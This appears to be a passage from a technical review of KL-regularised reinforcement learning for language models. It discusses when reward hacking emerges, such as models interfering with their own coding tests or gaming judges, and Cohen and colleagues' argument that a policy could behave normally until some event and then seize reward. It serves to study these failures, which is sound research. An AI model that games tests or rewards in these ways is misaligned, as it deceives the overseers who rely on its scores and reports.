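In three control runs without seeding, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps. Natural exposure was below 0.03 rewarded examples per step, at least 70 times lower than for any family that became the first exploit in a run. Such low exposure protects against exploitation, but the protection may be temporary. If their fitted curve holds far beyond the data, an exposure of 0.03 leads to exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps, and R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps.

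Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from a company that offers hosted training, goes further and argues that rarity only delays gaming. The company's researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, which they changed for each run. A word that initially appeared in 7.8% of the stories appeared in half of them after 11 training steps. Words that started at 1.6% and 0.3% took 18 and 45 steps, respectively, to reach half. The rarest word, which started at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

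These results don't show that exploits will emerge no matter how rare they are. At a rate of 0.16%, or about one story in 640, a model writing 128 stories per step would write the word about once every five steps. The experiment only covers divergences of up to 6.4 nats, so it doesn't show what happens at 11.5 nats, let alone 20. The lowest rates are also imprecise, since they match counts of one, two and three stories in 640.

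Coding experiments show that an exploit can start at a lower rate and still become the model's most common behavior. The benchmark consisted of medium and hard programming problems with a flaw that let a program interfere with its own tests. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it successfully exploited the flaw in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% it interfered with the tests while also solving the problem. Training on the same problems without the flaw left the rate at about 0%. In every run with the flaw, exploitation rose sharply within 80 to 100 steps, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

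At 256 samples per step, a rate of 0.09% means about one attempt every four steps, or an exposure of at most 0.23. In the main judge experiments, no family with an exposure below 1.92 took off. The two projects used different models, tasks and learning rates, so a threshold from one training setup isn't a safe limit for another.

The benchmark also suggests that training can make an exploit more common without directly reinforcing it. In one variant, every successful exploit was excluded from the updates, but the exploit rate still crept up to 0.9%. Correct answers that also interfered with the tests stayed in the training data, and reinforcing them apparently made the full exploit more likely.

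EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had the opposite difficulty in *Investigating reward hacking*. Its researchers assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with a vulnerable test program for each type. Although every problem contained enough information to work out the exploit, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

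The difference may be how well an exploit learned on one problem transfers to others. In the benchmark, a single trick worked on every problem, so each success could make the trick more likely everywhere. In the EleutherAI testbed, a success with one type of exploit helped only if the model generalized to other types, and fine-tuning experiments suggest that Qwen3 rarely did. After training on examples of 13 types, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the exploits of 13 new types when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the tests about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 5%. When an exploit transfers, successes on many prompts can help training find it, even though the penalty for using it applies separately on each prompt.

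### The same starting policy, different outcomes

Developers can't predict when gaming will begin from the starting exploit rate alone, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows. The paper covers 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, most of them with the same test-interference flaw. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were exploits. Some policies with a higher initial exploit rate took longer to reach onset. The same starting policy could also have very different onsets, depending on the order of the problems, the number of samples per problem and the learning rate. Even runs with identical settings differed because of chance in sampling.

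The KL penalty on the exploit can't explain this variation. The default β was 0.001, so an exploit with a starting rate of 0.09% would incur a penalty of only 0.007 units of reward, while passing the tests earned 3 units.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset. It replaces the language model with a small table that lists, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other output. At each step, the simulator samples outputs from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using coefficients learned from real runs. A rewarded exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others.

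The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the onset for eight training recipes with the larger one. The predicted median differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across recipes was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe were worse, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because a median of only five runs is noisy. The simulator's error was exactly zero for one recipe, which had a lower learning rate, probably because gaming never became dominant in it. In such cases, the evaluation records the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

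The results don't contradict those from the judge experiments. Lyu and colleagues mostly compared exploits within the same run, with the same model, problems and learning rate. Deng and colleagues varied those conditions, which can change which of two policies begins to game first. An exploit's starting rate is more useful for ranking exploits within one planned run than for deciding whether the run is safe.

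In several of these experiments, competition from successful honest responses slowed the discovery of exploits. In the judge experiments, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems, which the original model had solved 16.6% of the time, but never on easy ones, which it had solved 76.1% of the time. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so it reinforces an accepted response more strongly when fewer responses in the group are accepted. Judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems, so an accepted exploit was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly there as on easy ones.

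Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems made gaming begin earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers remain to compete with exploits. They used the simulator to help design four other orders, which in real training delayed the onset of gaming by an average of 96.6% relative to four simpler ones. Drawing more samples per problem could make gaming begin earlier, presumably because the model is more likely to discover an exploit early.

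Easy tasks don't always protect against exploits, though. When Prime Intellect added explicit writing rules to its prompts, a secretly rewarded word reached half of the outputs after 77 steps if the model could gradually improve at following seven rules. It took 38 steps if the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never did, and 47 if the only rule was one it always satisfied. The word earned extra reward on top of the score for following rules, so using it still raised the reward when the task was easy. An exploit can't raise the score this way if the judge already gives an honest answer full marks.

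### Estimating rates too low to observe

Lyu and colleagues measured starting rates by drawing 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each set of problems. If a family doesn't appear, its rate is probably below 0.075%, which was low enough to rule out a first exploit in their setup. But exploitation of the flaw in the coding benchmark grew from a starting rate of 0.09%, so finding no exploits in a few thousand samples gives little assurance, and counting also requires someone to recognize the exploit.

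EleutherAI tried to estimate smaller rates by importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model to write exploits without any reasoning, then had it generate reasoning that led to exploits. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and let it continue. They weighted each successful exploit in proportion to p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability of writing the opening y and q(y) is their procedure's probability of producing it.

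They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on exploits, and compared the estimates with direct counts.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. At step 1, the estimate implies a divergence of 19.6 nats, while the observed rate implies 8.1. At β = 0.02, this overstates the penalty by 0.23 units of reward. The error matters much more for discovery, because a developer would expect 0.003 exploits in a million samples when the true number was closer to 290. Later estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%.

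The estimates failed because the borrowed openings steered the model toward deliberate exploits, while most early exploits seemed accidental. In these, the model appeared to reason innocently and write code that happened to exploit the test. At step 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. Searching for reasoning about exploits can therefore miss the outputs that training reinforces first.

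The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The researchers used how quickly the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would exceed a rate of 10%. By about step 14, the slope ranked all 6 cases that did so above all 10 that did not. But 8 of those 10 came from models trained on ordinary or otherwise misaligned data, so the experiment mainly tested whether the method could recognize a model trained on exploits. EleutherAI itself considers the task too easy. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which presents exploits to the model, so it didn't test whether a model would discover them through reward.

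### Staying near the base model without a penalty

Reinforcement learning is on-policy when it trains on samples from the current policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the many ways to do well at a new task, on-policy training tends to favor those with a small KL divergence from the original model, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulls the model toward the distribution its examples came from, which may be far from the original model.

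The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Across many settings, they compared supervised fine-tuning to GRPO without a penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier ability.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO samples from the current policy and learns from wrong answers. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions. Two sampled from the policy and two used fixed examples, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with much less divergence than the other two, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

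They tested the link with forgetting in a small image classifier that indicated whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by giving any digit of the same parity. The forward KL on this new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about recognizing clothes, and the reverse KL explained 93%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%. Supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning if its labels came from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. The advantage of on-policy training thus appears to come from the distribution it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself.

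With pass/fail rewards, the theory divides training into two repeated steps. The first discards failed samples, which conditions the current policy on passing, and the second moves the network toward that conditioned distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to the closest always-passing policy that the model can represent, but neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. One condition is that the policy gives every output some probability, and such a policy can't pass every time, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit.

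This preference for nearby solutions comes from the starting point and the sampling, and a small gain in reward can outweigh it. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs. One policy passes 93% of the time and almost matches the conditioned base model. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

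If training did reach the closest always-passing policy, the ratio of gamed to honest passes would be the same as in the base model, so the bias would favor whichever was more likely there. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers and successful actions, so their experiments don't show what happens when an exploit can earn the same reward.

The coding experiments suggest that low base probability protects only weakly against exploits. In some of the benchmark runs, exploits that didn't solve the problem replaced correct answers that also interfered with the tests, although both earned full reward. Deng and colleagues report a similar shift with a second flaw, which gave full reward to any program that passed a few visible examples. At first, programs passed more often through genuine but faulty attempts than by memorizing the examples, but memorization eventually dominated. Training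 can reinforce a trick that works on many problems whenever it succeeds on any of them, and this can outweigh a lower starting probability.

On-policy training might also make gaming harder to notice. It preserves earlier abilities when a model learns an honest skill. If the same is true when a model learns an exploit, a model that games one kind of test could still score normally on unrelated benchmarks.

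## Simple behaviours that are paid for once in a long episode

An agent that writes thousands of tokens in one episode can start a rewarding pattern early and continue it until the end. Most of the divergence from the base model comes from starting the pattern. The base model predicts each token from all the text before it, so it also tends to continue the pattern once it appears.

### Adding up the divergence

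The divergence over a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at its individual tokens:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ E[KL(π(next token | text so far) ‖ π0(next token | text so far))], summed over all positions

The KL divergence is an expectation over texts that the policy writes. The term for each token is close to zero wherever the base model, given the same preceding text, would continue as the policy does, however unlikely the base model was to write that preceding text itself.

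Suppose a task involves thirty decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.6, regardless of the earlier ones. A policy that always decides correctly diverges from the base model by −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats per decision, or 15.3 nats in all. Now suppose the base model falls into a repetitive pattern in one episode out of 1,000 and then always continues it. A policy that always follows the pattern diverges by 6.9 nats, all of them at the start. Both figures agree with the earlier formula for a strategy's divergence, since the base model gets all thirty decisions right only about once in 4.5 million episodes.

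The pattern doesn't have to be certain to continue. The table gives the cost in nats of each strategy for episodes of different lengths.

| Steps | Always deciding correctly | Pattern that continues with probability 0.9 | Pattern that continues with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 153.2 | 38.4 | 9.9 |

This contrast depends on the decisions being independent under the base model. If the base model got everything right in 60% of episodes and everything wrong in the rest, the first correct decision would make all the others certain, and always being right would add only 0.51 nats of divergence. Real tasks probably lie in between. A careful start makes further care more likely, but each step of a hard problem can also require something the earlier steps don't reveal. A behaviour that adds divergence only once isn't necessarily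 gaming, since answering in French instead of English is also a single switch.

Length affects the reward as well. Suppose each correct decision earns 0.1, the grader also gives 0.1 for each step of an empty pattern, and β = 0.1. Outside the pattern, the optimal policy raises the rate of correct decisions from 60% to 80%. Each ordinary step multiplies the total weight of the ordinary episodes by 0.4 + 0.6e = 2.03, while each step of the pattern multiplies its weight by e = 2.72. Over T steps, the odds of the pattern to ordinary work are therefore

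(0.001/0.999) · (2.72/2.03)^T

| Steps in the episode | Share of episodes that follow the pattern |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 40 | 99% |

The rewards per step, β and the pattern's base rate are the same in every row, so a pattern that is negligible in short test episodes can dominate long ones. It would become rarer with length only if it earned less than about 0.071 per step, the net value of an ordinary step under the optimal policy. If the reward is given only once, at the end, the gain from the pattern doesn't grow with length, but thirty correct decisions still incur a larger KL penalty than ten.

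### How predictable a pattern becomes

Verbatim repetition is the simplest pattern of this kind. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied it in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences and short structured texts up to 200 times and recorded the probability each model assigned to every repeated token. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of continuing exceeded 6.5 in ten of the models. Log-odds of 6.5 correspond to 0.0015 nats per token, so a thousand more tokens would add 1.5 nats. The true average would be higher, because the less predictable tokens raise it more than they raise the median.

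Chen and Wang also prove that, under ordinary sampling, a loop has a positive probability of never ending if the chances of leaving it at each repetition add up to a finite number. Otherwise, the model eventually leaves. When the sum is finite, a policy could repeat itself forever with a finite total divergence from the model.

The patterns a model is more likely to start also tend to be the ones it is more likely to continue. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences with a higher initial probability gained more from repetition. But a loop can become predictable even if the model is unlikely to start it, as it did when Chen and Wang supplied the repetitions themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in reasoning models: the more a model repeats a text, the more probability it gives to repeating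 it again, whatever started the loop.

Desirable behavior can work the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. When they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the model mostly continued the refusal. They also found that, on harmful answers written in advance, the chat version's divergence from the pretrained version was concentrated in the first few tokens.

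### Four premises about imitators

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that the KL penalty is unreliable for much more capable agents because a simple behaviour can incur it just once in a long episode. They treat the base model as an imitator, trained to predict what trusted people do. In the setting they consider, the reward is imperfect, and an agent can come close to the maximum only by doing something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward. They conclude from four premises that limiting divergence from the imitator may not prevent this, even though the trusted people would never do it.

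In a novel situation, a well-calibrated imitator has to give some probability to many responses. For example, an imitator trained on years of email from an office's staff might have to predict what they will write during the first flood in the building's history. Its training data don't determine what they will write, so it gives some probability even to responses the staff would never choose.

Simple behaviors keep a noticeable share of that probability. Pipis and colleagues prove one way this can happen. Suppose the right action varies among n possibilities and a learner can't tell which one fits the context, while an easy action has probability p in every context. The learner then does best by giving the easy action its full probability p and each of the others (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right action falls from 70% to 14%, while the easy one stays at 30%. *The No Free Lunch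 Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also gives direct evidence that language models favor simplicity. The probability that GPT-3 models gave to number sequences fell exponentially with the sequences' complexity. The larger models gave more probability to simple sequences than the smaller ones did, so scale alone may not remove this tendency.

Near-optimal pursuit of reward can be described briefly, even if it is hard to do. For example, a chess program can consist of the rules and an instruction to search for a winning move. With unlimited time it would play perfectly, yet it would be far shorter than a full description of how any particular grandmaster plays.

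The remaining premise is that reinforcement learning can find and amplify such a behavior. If the imitator gives a policy a one-in-a-million chance, sampling would almost never produce it, but an optimizer can adopt it with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues make the argument exact using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of programs that predicted well.

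Their first theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time, such as the calendar reaching 2040. Choose any level of expected reward below the maximum, judged by the predictor's own forecasts of the environment. The theorem guarantees that some policy exceeds this level while diverging from the imitator by no more than

Δ · ln 2 nats

from then on. Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and a number that sets the target, plus a fixed overhead. (The paper prints the bound as Δ/ln 2, which is valid but looser than its proof allows.)

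The proof pairs each program s that predicts the people's actions with a variant, s′. The variant makes the same predictions as s until E has happened, and from then on predicts that the people will follow the reward-seeking policy. Writing s′ takes at most Δ more bits than writing s, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. Data from before E cannot change the relative weight of the two programs, because their predictions are identical until then. When E first happens, the variants together therefore still hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

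The imitator therefore assigns any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy assigns it. The log-ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most Δ · ln 2, however many more steps the policy takes. With Δ = 20, the twins hold about a millionth of the weight, and the bound is 13.9 nats.

More training data would help only insofar as more simple events would already have happened, since a past event can no longer separate a program from its twin. A policy can also wait for a suitable event without using any of its KL budget, by imitating the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the description "step one trillion" is barely longer than "step one thousand". However, this result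 doesn't bound how soon the simplest event will occur, and it might come after the agent's lifetime ends.

The size of Δ also matters. This overhead covers code for searching through possible actions and applying Bayes' rule, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as small. But 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats. At β = 0.001 that subtracts only 0.55 units of reward over a lifetime, but a limit of 20 nats on total KL divergence would rule the behaviour out. The theorem is important because its bound doesn't depend on episode length or the amount of data, but it doesn't show that the bound is low for any real system.

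### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The proof also shows why a policy can resemble an imitator without resembling the people the imitator was trained to imitate. Training the imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator) and fine-tuning limits KL(policy‖imitator), but neither limits KL(policy‖people).

Suppose the people never do a certain thing, and the imitator does it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. In a milder case, the people do the thing once in a billion episodes and the imitator once in 1,000. A policy that always does it diverges from the people by 20.7 nats and from the imitator by 6.9. The imitator's mistake adds only about 0.001 nats to its training loss, so training does little to correct it.

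A model trained to imitate another can do simple things that the other rarely does, such as repeating itself. Pipis and colleagues compared OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, with its teacher on competition mathematics. When both always chose the most probable next token, the student got stuck in loops in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. The student looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Loops largely disappeared at higher sampling temperatures, where the models chose less probable tokens more often. Ordinary samples can therefore make a behaviour look rarer than it would be after optimization.

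### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's lines. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available pretrained model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

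The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat but couldn't find a workable coefficient. Once the policy found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and any penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They instead gave each episode a fixed KL budget. At each token, the policy set the share of the remaining budget to use, and the system mixed the policy's proposed distribution with the base model's so that the KL divergence matched that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half of 6 million training steps. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

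With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Silent exchanges use few tokens, so more of them fit into an episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned the full 1.0, an episode would hold six and earn 6, while an episode of silent exchanges at 10 tokens each would hold 25 and earn 12.5.

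Much of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little. The policy also switched once from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it used almost all of it moving toward silence, but it didn't always become silent and never switched to single spacing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose each side, and their margins of error are two to five points.

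| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats vs. base model | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 4.0% vs. 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs. base model | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% |
| 20 nats vs. 10 nats | 17.7% vs. 82.3% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

The less optimized teacher won every comparison on both questions. The judge was a single older model, which is a crude way to assess teaching, but a better judge would be very unlikely to prefer the silence.

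Finally, the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total divergence budgets the same and trained for another 3 million steps. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, to a harmless-looking 0.04 nats for the 20-nat budget. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the episode came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total divergence.

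They also argue that the policy was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. If a policy that is always silent diverges from the base model by 10 nats, the base model must be silent in at least one in about 22,000 episodes. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The 10-nat policy wasn't always silent, and Mixtral's training text may include blank templates and damaged transcripts.

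### How far the argument reaches

The experiment shows a policy switching to a simple behavior and continuing it with little additional KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the premise that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple in its own right, and it happened to score well under this reward. A reward that only a long and varied plan could satisfy would be a harder test.

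Solomonoff induction is also an idealization that no computer can carry out exactly. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that if a problem arises there, developers should expect it in increasingly careful real systems. That is a reason for concern, but the proof relies on measuring simplicity by a program's length and ignoring its running time, so an exhaustive search through every possible future counts as simple. A language model has a fixed amount of computation per token and can't run such a search. GPT-3's preference for simple number sequences doesn't show that a model reserves probability for "behave normally until 2040, then maximize reward".

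The argument is consistent with imitators being safe on their own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. They also reject what they call the "Simplicity of Optimality" argument, which they attribute to Krueger and which resembles the third premise here. Their position is compatible with this one because, if the treacherous twins hold a millionth of the weight, a system that only samples from the imitator will almost never follow them, but an optimizer allowed 14 nats of KL divergence can follow them every time.

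In *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suspects that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly restrains long-term plans, so that a model could write elegant paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to game the reward. The sum over tokens supports part of this. After a persuasive enough argument for cheating, the base model may well give cheating a high probability, so the act itself adds little divergence. But the policy still has to write the argument, and the total divergence can't fall below that of the strategy as a whole. The persuasive paragraphs help only if the base model is fairly likely to write something like them.

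Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes, could make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the base model perfectly imitates the trusted people. Total variation distance treats a rise from 0% to 1% the same as one from 50% to 51%, whereas a finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that the base model would never take.

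### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator to the design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the people it imitates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to act.

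Suppose two hypotheses about how an assistant handles a message survive, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Action | Hypothesis A (0.9) | Hypothesis B (0.1) | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.80 |
| Forward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delete | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.15 |

A policy that always deletes the message diverges from the Bayesian average by 4.2 nats, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite because one credible hypothesis assigns zero probability to deletion.

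If the true description of the people being imitated is among the hypotheses that the pessimistic imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than those people do. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the people. Ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee this. The true description stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. To make that probability high, developers have to set α well below w, even though they don't know w.

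A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and leads to more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound is enormous. Since α has to be smaller than w, it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

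Their toy example did far better than the bound suggests. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients needed a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of those. The bound on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses began with equal weight. But the example guaranteed that the true description was among the hypotheses, which is unrealistic for human behavior.

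Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward it. But where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant hypothesis. Models trained on similar text could all assign some probability to the same simple behavior, and the minimum of their probabilities would then also be above zero.

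A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested penalizing divergence at several scales. A conversation whose tokens each look normal might have a very abnormal summary, such as "the teacher ignores the student". The commenter noted that the idea would need testing to see whether summaries separate good policies from bad ones.

Others in the discussion objected that the remedy fails when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can recognize and reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit a superhuman system, though they expect "decently-superhuman performance". The pessimistic imitator gives low probability to any step that is unlikely under at least one credible hypothesis about human behavior, whether the step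 is a trick or a discovery. When its hypotheses make different predictions, it requests help from people, who may not know what to do either.

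## How much true quality a given divergence buys

The examples so far mostly compared a few distinct strategies, such as solving a task and exploiting its grader. But quality often varies by degrees, so it also matters how much a policy can raise average quality within a given divergence from the base model. When the proxy reward equals the true reward, optimizing it gives the best policy at that divergence, so a policy trained on an imperfect proxy can't have a higher true reward at the same divergence.

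### The square-root law

If the true rewards of the base model's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base model can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K).

The proof starts from the earlier result that no policy's reward minus penalty can exceed β · ln Z. For a bell curve, β · ln Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). Rearranging gives

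gain in average reward ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest when β = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so the bound is σ√(2K). The optimal policy reaches this bound exactly by shifting the whole bell curve upward without changing its width.

The same rule applied earlier to the length of answers, where a shift of d standard deviations took at least d²/2 nats. The returns diminish, since a gain of one standard deviation takes half a nat and a gain of four takes 8. The rule also explains why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained.

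*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the same limit applies whenever the tails of the reward distribution are no fatter than those of a bell curve of width σ. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit. If the tails are somewhat fatter, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K.

The square root is only an upper bound for most reward distributions. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact gain of the optimal policy:

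gain = β · [KL(π\*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π\*)]

The formula follows from the log-ratio of an output's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the base model, which is r(x)/β − ln Z. Averaging this over the optimal policy's outputs gives the first divergence, and averaging it over the base model's outputs gives the negative of the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels ln Z, so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain divided by β. When the base model's rewards follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root law.

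The bound can be far from tight for pass/fail rewards. If the base model passes 10% of the time, a divergence of 2.3 nats is enough to pass every time, which raises the pass rate by 0.9. More divergence can't raise it further, but the simpler bound mentioned earlier, √(K/2), is already 1.07 at 2.3 nats and keeps growing.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n makes it possible to check the law without any training. As noted earlier, it multiplies an output's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. The log-ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. The average of ln u over the selected outputs is −1/n, which gives

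KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 diverges from the base model by 5.9 nats. For normally distributed rewards, the table compares the average gain from best-of-n with the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same divergence.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n (standard deviations) | Limit, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
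| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n gets between 92% and 95% of the possible gain in these cases, although it makes no attempt to limit its divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the divergence formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards, best-of-n can't diverge from it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence when the n samples are likely to include duplicates. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for answers of a paragraph or more. This analysis assumes that no two outputs have the same reward. With a pass/fail test, many outputs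 tie, and if ties are broken at random, the divergence can't exceed −ln p, where p is the base model's pass rate, however long the outputs are.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. They estimated the theoretical limit from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt, using the same covariance formula that predicts changes in sycophancy. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000. GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization) gained much less reward at the same divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. These gains were in the reward that the methods optimized, so they measure how efficiently each method used its divergence, not whether the answers were better.

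### When the reward is only a proxy

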